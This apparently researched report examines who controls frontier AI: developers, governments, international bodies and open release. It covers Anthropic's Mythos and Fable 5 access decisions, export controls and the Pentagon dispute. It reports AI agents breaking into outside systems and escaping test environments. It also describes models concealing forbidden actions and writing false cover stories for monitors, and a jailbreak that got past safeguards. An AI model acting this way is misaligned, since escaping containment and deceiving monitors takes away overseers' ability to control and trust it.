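# Who should control powerful AI systems: the positions of companies and governments

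## What control of AI means and who could hold it

Control of artificial intelligence (AI) is both an engineering problem and a political dispute. An engineer who asks whether people control an AI system usually wants to know whether it will follow its operators' orders and stop when they tell it to. A legislator who asks may want to know which company or ministry gets to decide whether the system should exist. AI companies, national governments and United Nations officials all claim some part of that decision or assign it to somebody else. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, complains mostly that companies and the government assign the decision to others: company leaders say that only the government can slow them down, the government leaves the pace to the market, and both cite a race with China as justification.

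Three terms help clarify the argument. Technical control is people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system while it runs. Decision rights are the power to decide whether an AI system is built, who may use it and for what. Human authority means that people, not AI systems, make society's political and governing decisions.

People debating AI in public often switch between these meanings of control without saying so. Rhodes asks who is in control, answers with companies and governments, and then asks readers to imagine AI agents disrupting a power grid, which is a different worry. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, reportedly told staff that AI models will inevitably escape human control and that they therefore had to build the technology before other companies did. Battelle Media's *The Essential Question*, which relays that report from The Information,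 calls the reasoning a self-serving contradiction. Musk's argument starts with technical control and ends with decision rights. In a remark that Battelle Media also quotes, Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT developer OpenAI, separated the two by naming loss of control and the centralisation of power as the two biggest risks in AI.

### A power grid as an example

Suppose a national grid operator puts an AI agent in charge of its network. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as operating software, without a person approving each step. The grid agent forecasts demand, tells power stations how much to generate, opens and closes switches and, in a shortage, chooses which districts lose power. A developer in another country trained the agent's underlying model. Engineers watch from a control room and can use a command to return the grid to manual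 operation. An energy regulator answers to an elected parliament.

One evening, the agent keeps switching power lines after the engineers have sent the stop command. The engineers have the right to shut it down, the regulator can order them to do so, and parliament can ban such agents next week. None of these powers can stop the agent in time, because a blackout can spread across a region in minutes. The country has lost technical control of the agent but still has its decision rights and human authority.

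Now suppose the stop command works perfectly, but the foreign developer changes the terms on which it rents out the model. It withdraws the version that the grid operator depends on, or refuses a use that the regulator requires. Ministers still govern and the engineers can still halt the agent at any moment, but they cannot keep it running or set its limits, because people in a company abroad now make those decisions. Decision rights can also disappear. If a thief posts the model's parameters online, nobody can decide any longer who uses it.

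People can lose authority to an AI system even if it never malfunctions and nobody steals it. Suppose an agent that plans a country's energy supply obeys its instructions, and its plans turn out better than the ministry's year after year. The ministry begins to adopt the agent's decisions on questions that used to fill election campaigns, such as when to close the coal plants, what poor households pay, and whether a hospital district or an aluminium smelter loses power first in a cold January. Members of parliament approve the plans unread. People can still switch the agent off, and have the legal right to, but they no longer govern their energy supply.

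Whether a parliament has lent its power or given it away depends on whether anybody could still do the work if it took the power back. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted in Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more, even if no machine has seized power. Engineers who have not balanced a grid by hand for two decades might have a stop command but not dare to use it. The three kinds of control are separate in principle, but losing one can weaken the others.

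According to Castro, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, distinguishes between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The grid example makes this distinction somewhat hard to apply. Matching supply to demand from second to second looks like a task, but ranking the hospital against the smelter is a political decision, and the same software might do both within a minute. Amodei was responding to *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), which drew partly on unnamed sources and opened a quarrel over whether people should hand some decisions to AI at all.

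It matters which kind of control a proposal is meant to protect, because protecting one kind can weaken another. An agent that always obeys gives more power to whoever commands it. Amodei raised this worry about states in September 2026, saying that a single government could abuse the technology, The News International's *Dario Amodei reveals who he would trust with control over AI* (2026) reports. Clear decision rights, however, are of little use if nobody can steer the system. Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) applies that point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. The op-ed argues that a system that can alter its own design with little oversight may become hard to audit or contain, and so change who remains in charge. It also concedes to sceptics that current models are unreliable and that predictions about this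 process remain disputed.

### Frontier models and why few can train them

Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that meet this definition change as new ones come out, so some laws instead set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training.

To make such a model, a developer collects an enormous amount of text, code and images and trains a neural network to predict pieces of it. After each round of predictions, software adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors. Further training rewards the model for following instructions and finishing tasks. This training occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the developer also pays for failed attempts. Few organisations have all the chips, electricity, experienced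 staff and money this requires.

In a November 2026 speech covered by The Straits Times' *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that five technology companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The owners of this capacity are not always the companies that train the models, since some developers rent their computing from larger companies. A data-centre owner therefore has some influence over a developer, and a chip maker has some influence over both. The Korea Times' *AI supremacy* (2026) counts semiconductor supply chains and large data sets among the strategic assets, alongside the models.

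Running a trained model costs far less than training one, and copying its parameters costs almost nothing. So although only a few organisations can create a frontier model, many more could run one if they obtained its parameters.

### The candidates and their instruments

Four kinds of holder come up again and again in the debate over decision rights.

| Candidate | Instruments | Where they stop |
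|---|---|---|
| Developers | Access to the model; contracts with customers; ownership of the company | A rival may allow what one developer refuses |
| National governments | Law and the courts; licences to train or release a model; contracts as a large customer; ownership, if the state buys or takes over a developer | Foreign developers may lie out of reach, and few outsiders can check the government's own use |
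| International bodies | Treaties, with inspection where member states agree to it | States can decline to join, and members must enforce the terms at home |
| The public, through open release | Possession of a copy; the licence that comes with it | Nobody can recall a copy, and few people can train a successor |

Access is the most immediate of these instruments. Most customers never hold a copy of a frontier model but send requests to machines that the developer runs or rents, and the developer can monitor, refuse or cut off those requests. This makes restricted releases possible, in which a developer chooses who may use its strongest models. A contract adds written promises. OpenAI (2026) stated on 2 March that its agreement with the Pentagon rules out domestic surveillance of Americans, and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services. This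 is the company's own description of the terms, and such a contract binds only its two parties.

Battelle Media quotes an editor at the libertarian magazine Reason, who calls politicians the last people to safeguard any industry and wants the major AI firms to safeguard AI on their own. A reply in the same article is that the AI industry is the last body one should trust to safeguard itself. Türk objects on grounds of legitimacy more than competence. He sees a select few governing the technology with almost no checks or accountability, and he asks who decides what risks humanity takes.

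Law usually works after the fact. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition, neither of which is specific to AI. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state's complaint cites possible cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. The state seeks a court order against the conduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that it also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If each of the roughly 80 losses of control the state alleges counted as one violation, the penalties would total about $200,000 per defendant, though a court could count violations differently and arrive at a far larger sum.

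Under a licensing system, a developer must satisfy an authority before it trains or releases a model. Mail & Guardian proposes licence conditions such as capability tests, independent audits and limits on access to computing for models near dangerous thresholds. Türk argued for regulation by comparing AI to a bottle of milk, which he said cannot reach a shop without layers of testing and rules. Mail & Guardian concedes that rules take time, while models can change sharply from one release to the next. Some political leaders also regard such safeguards as barriers to innovation. An owner does not need a new rule for each release, because it can replace the people who make the decisions. Ownership also gives the same party both the model and the power over it.

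International bodies have had little power beyond persuasion. Türk said he had written to the frontier companies urging them to adopt effective safeguards. The Korea Times op-ed argues that no single corporation or state should have unilateral control, and calls for international checks and balances backed by democratic accountability. Amodei told an interviewer that he would accept some kind of joint governance by a coalition of elected governments, though he balked at the phrase "handing over".

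When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the trained parameters, which spreads decision rights to anyone with enough hardware to run and change the model. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets, holds that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety and that every defender needs broad access. He said this in a statement that OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July, after OpenAI's models had broken into his company's systems. By then, Hugging Face had begun to contain the intrusion with open-source models of its own. The usual objection to open release is that attackers would get the same access.

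Parekh (2026), in *AI*, arranges the possible answers to "who decides" from narrowest to widest: one AI, a few labs, one government, two governments, or billions of people. The last four are groups of humans who could compete for the right to decide. An AI that decided for everyone would instead end human authority, no matter who built it.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several developers entered outside systems without authorisation. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had carried it out during an internal test. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5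 had taken unauthorised actions in one of its tests. According to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, Meta disclosed on 5 August that its AI had entered one company's systems, and Google disclosed on 18 September that its AI had entered those of three companies in May. The timeline also records that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed on 24 September that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health-statistics portal on 18 June. By 2 October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

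How far people had lost technical control is debatable. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* points out that OpenAI's agents got around restrictions meant to contain them, whereas Anthropic, Google and Meta blamed misconfigured test environments. In the British test, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the Claude models in both sets of incidents were also deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards. Industry critics attribute many of the episodes to poor security at the companies. That explanation fits a misconfigured test well but fits the Hugging Face case less well, because the agents there defeated a barrier that OpenAI had put up, although people eventually stopped them.

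Stopping an agent can also take longer than noticing that it has escaped. California alleges that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during a training run on 20 September. According to the complaint, the company detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. California also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control but admitted to more than 80 when investigators asked. No court has tested these claims, and IBTimes UK cautions that the larger number does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI told NPR that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

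The incidents also bear on decision rights because they arose in testing and training rather than in customers' use of a product. The more capable of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release, so a rule about who may use released models would not have covered it. Outsiders also depended on the developers to learn what had happened. Google disclosed its three cases only after The Wall Street Journal inquired, and Albanese complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the Australian one. In late September, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and then delayed a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers voiced safety concerns. The company announced both decisions itself. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, notes that the agreement the largest developers signed at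 the White House on 29 September gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

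## Developers deciding who may use their strongest models

By default, the company that trains a frontier model decides who can use it and which version they get. A developer can give a bank's security team a model that will write attack code, and give everyone else the same model with that ability blocked. Developers do much of this blocking with classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and stop those that look dangerous. Anthropic split a model this way in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards against risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners.

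### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began this practice with Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff started using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. Testers then found that it could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic gives this ability as its reason for not putting Mythos Preview on general sale.

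On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before other developers' models gave attackers the same abilities, which it later estimated would take six to twelve months. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Most of the evidence of danger came from Anthropic, but the company published technical details of some flaws that software makers had already patched, and outside testers, including government bodies, had also examined the model.

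Anthropic chose the partners, including Amazon and Google, which are also large investors in the company. It invited maintainers of open-source software to apply. Organisations had no formal way to appeal a rejection.

The White House also influenced who could use Mythos, though no licence or published rule gave it that power. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* relays a Bloomberg report, based on an unnamed official, that the administration opposed a plan to bring the total to about 120 organisations. The administration was reportedly worried about security and a shortage of computing power. A company spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) replied that computing was not a constraint and that talks about adding more organisations continued. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, after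 what its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes as several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the US government. Informal pressure like this is hard to contest because there is no order to challenge.

### How a safety framework binds its author

Anthropic noted in a footnote to the system card that its safety framework had not required it to hold Mythos Preview back. A safety framework is a developer's written policy for handling dangerous capabilities. It names a capability threshold, commits the company to testing whether a model has crossed it, and sets out the safeguards required if it has.

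Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) restricts use most clearly in the case of biological weapons. A model crosses one threshold if it could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to use classifiers, vet any users it exempts from them, reward people who report ways around them, and protect the model's parameters from theft. Version 3.0 of the policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by an AI system, and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks.

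OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, does cover cyberattacks. Under its April 2025 version, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. A model that can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help would be rated Critical.

The tests leave a good deal to judgement. Mythos Preview scored so high on many of Anthropic's objective tests that they no longer measured its limits. The company relied instead on performance trends, which it calls noisy, and staff impressions, which it calls inherently subjective. Its threshold for automated research is an AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached this threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes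 the final decision.

Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and covers legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents. It can also rewrite the policy. Its version history lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). One of the 2026 revisions gave some power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company. The trust may now request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

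Critics can at least hold Anthropic to its written policy, which requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. The online critique *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* accuses the company of failing to meet this requirement. The dispute is about when the release took place. Anthropic counts from 7 April, when it announced the model, but it also says that many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks.

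### The pledge to pause

The biggest rewrite of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day its staff got access to Mythos Preview. Under the old policy, the company promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe.

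Version 3.0 removed the trigger, so Anthropic is no longer obliged to pause. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic expects to take regardless of what its competitors do from a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following alone. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* reports that the company would consider slowing down if it had a "significant lead" or strong evidence that all developers of highly capable models were taking robust safety measures. If rivals pressed on with weaker protections, it would "not necessarily" delay. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as every company is.

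Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the newest models. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument is plausible, but any developer can use it to justify continuing, and each judges for itself whether its rivals are careful enough. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

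### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for this class of model. Anthropic says it doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch, and that testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Either Anthropic finished the safeguards in the final week, or its 2 June statement was already out of date.

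On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company announced that day, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was switching off both models for everyone. It explained on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Officials may have wanted a shutdown from the start. A source close to the company told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that officials had first asked by phone for Fable 5 to be taken down within 90 minutes.

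Their reasons are less clear. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the underlying model's full cyber abilities, and that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything.

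Anthropic says that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the jailbreak look trivial, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test, whereas the officials who called the jailbreak serious spoke anonymously. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. Anthropic says that the same center tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

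The order also relied on a broader reading of export law than the department had used before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving customers remote access to software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

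Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order. Four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked which criteria the department would use to restore access and "who in the administration decides". Kessler told the House committee that orders issued by letter do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application does.

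On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved US organisations. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic promised in exchange to look for and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which by its own figures blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests.

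In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. It objected that blocking models over a single narrow jailbreak would halt almost every new release if that standard were applied across the industry.

### OpenAI's staged release and its shelved model

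OpenAI avoided an order of this kind by agreeing to limits in advance. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request, and called this a short-term step towards wider access. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not voluntarily submit it for government screening before release. Companies that decline risk a licence requirement, which makes the restrictions hard to call voluntary.

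OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, giving some customers access before others, because it had rated the model's cyber capabilities Critical. Under the 2025 framework, a model with a Critical rating can still be released, but its safeguards have to meet a higher standard. OpenAI's leadership decides whether they do, on the advice of an internal safety group. A customer waiting for a later stage could ask OpenAI to reconsider or buy from a rival, but could not appeal to an independent body.

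OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra soon after its September training pause, and the public got no access to it. The researchers who raised the alarm and the people who acted on it all worked for OpenAI. In November, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work. These pauses are evidence that companies can delay despite competition. They are weaker evidence that companies can be trusted to pause when it matters most, because the company that calls a pause also decides when to end it.

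### Models that may never leave the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Its sources are more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. They described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for human monitors. Some insiders want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones.

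Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests, partly explains this. If a model can score higher by getting around a restriction, training may teach it to do so. Researchers have tried to catch this by reading the steps a model writes before it answers, but this works only as long as those steps reflect what the model is doing.

Outsiders cannot check the claims about containment because they rest on unnamed employees' descriptions of unpublished tests. But some of what the employees said matches the public record. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. In April, Anthropic acknowledged in the Mythos Preview system card that its models had on rare occasions taken forbidden actions and, even more rarely, seemed to conceal them. It also admitted to oversights in its testing that could have led it to overestimate how well monitoring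 the models' written reasoning works. This evidence supports the employees' account of the kind of behaviour, but not of how common or severe it has become.

Neither company's published reply disputed the account. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The company explains why in its policy: it expects sabotage risk to appear first inside AI companies, where a heavily used model could manipulate the training of its successors. Internal-only use would also mean that only the developer had its strongest model. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants the employees to speak to the public directly, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to put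 off action until next year.

### Knowledge, speed and the lack of a mandate

Developers know their own models best. Anthropic's staff had worked with Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it, and when the Commerce Department objected to Fable 5, Anthropic was in a position to train a classifier to address the objection. A developer can also change its safeguards or cut off access far faster than a legislature can pass a law.

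These advantages have limits. Researchers at Amazon, not Anthropic, reported the Fable 5 jailbreak, and the Commerce Department acted within three days of the launch. Developers also earn money from the releases they are judging. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and Anthropic has since listed its shares on Nasdaq, so it now also answers to public shareholders.

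Even a developer with perfect judgement would lack a mandate. Dario Amodei raised this objection to his own position in a November 2025 interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, saying that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. Asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered that no one had. In line with this, Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which leading developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

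On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced the improvised partner list for its cyber models with three access tiers. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work, and Anthropic still decides which teams qualify.

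## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who sets the limits on use

A developer can choose its customers and also set terms for how they use its models. In early 2026 Anthropic fell out over two such terms with the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Neither side disputed the facts she sets out, but many come from sworn statements by Anthropic's staff that the government did not rebut.

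### The contract and the two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

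Claude Gov came with a usage policy, a list of things customers promise not to do with the model. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

Anthropic had formal decision rights over Claude Gov but no technical means of enforcing these limits. Once it had handed the model over to the department or a contractor, it could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down, and it might never have learned of a breach.

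In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

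Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On 15 January he wrote that Anthropic had based the limits on how its models behave and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

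He went further in an essay published the same month, calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A better model could resolve the concern about reliability but not the one about totalitarianism, because a more reliable autonomous weapon would be more useful to an abusive government.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

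Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with it. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

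Amodei responded publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the technology could not handle some uses safely and reliably, and that others could undermine democratic values. He said the company could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

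The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those, like the Pentagon, that depended on it. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade any company that does business with the US military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which on its face covered work unrelated to defence. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began dropping Claude within days.

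The formal designation was based on a four-page memo that Michael dated 2 March, one business day after the announcement. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and the next day Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

The military kept using Claude in the meantime. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites Al Jazeera's report that US forces had also used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In his memo, Michael complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in an operation that is not named in the court record. His evidence was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive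 to a software vendor. Amodei had already told the department that the company had no objection.

### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal as Anthropic was losing its place there. OpenAI says the deal rules out domestic surveillance of Americans. Within hours of Anthropic losing the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI, a competitor, Amodei criticized the deal in an internal memo that The Information later published. He called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater" and said much of their public messaging was lies.

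OpenAI's surveillance term sounds much like one that the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic. How much it restricts depends on whether it covers surveillance that current law permits. A term that prohibits only illegal surveillance still allows "any lawful use", whereas Anthropic wanted a limit because it thought the law had gaps.

Hegseth's January memorandum applies to any AI services that Google and xAI sell to the department, so "any lawful use" is the standard term for them too. His remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that they accepted the term without objecting. But he said this while bargaining with Anthropic, and Lin's order quotes neither Google's nor xAI's contract. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

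### Two supply-chain laws and two courts

The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude. Anthropic accepted that, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A supply-chain designation goes further, because it also keeps a company's products out of work that other contractors do for the department. Hegseth relied on two statutes for the designation, and Anthropic challenged both on 9 March.

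| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | A person may sabotage, extract data from or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals, Washington |
| Early ruling | 26 March: sanctions suspended | 8 April: request to suspend the designation refused |
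| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

The cases went to different courts because challenges under FASCSA go directly to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In its April ruling, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Together, the two early rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

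Lin's August judgment depended on the meaning of "adversary". Congress passed Section 3252 in 2010 out of concern about hidden sabotage, and the District Court held that a company which openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government abandoned that claim in court and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. But Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers test before the department approves it. The government also conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model.

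By the government's own account, a lack of trust set Anthropic apart. Michael's memo attributed the rising risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found procedural faults, including that the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence, as the department's rules require. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic. But Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's directive to the agencies exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin stressed that the department may choose its own AI supplier.

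The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result and upheld the FASCSA designation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. Katsas wrote the September opinion, which found "ample support" for the department's position (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

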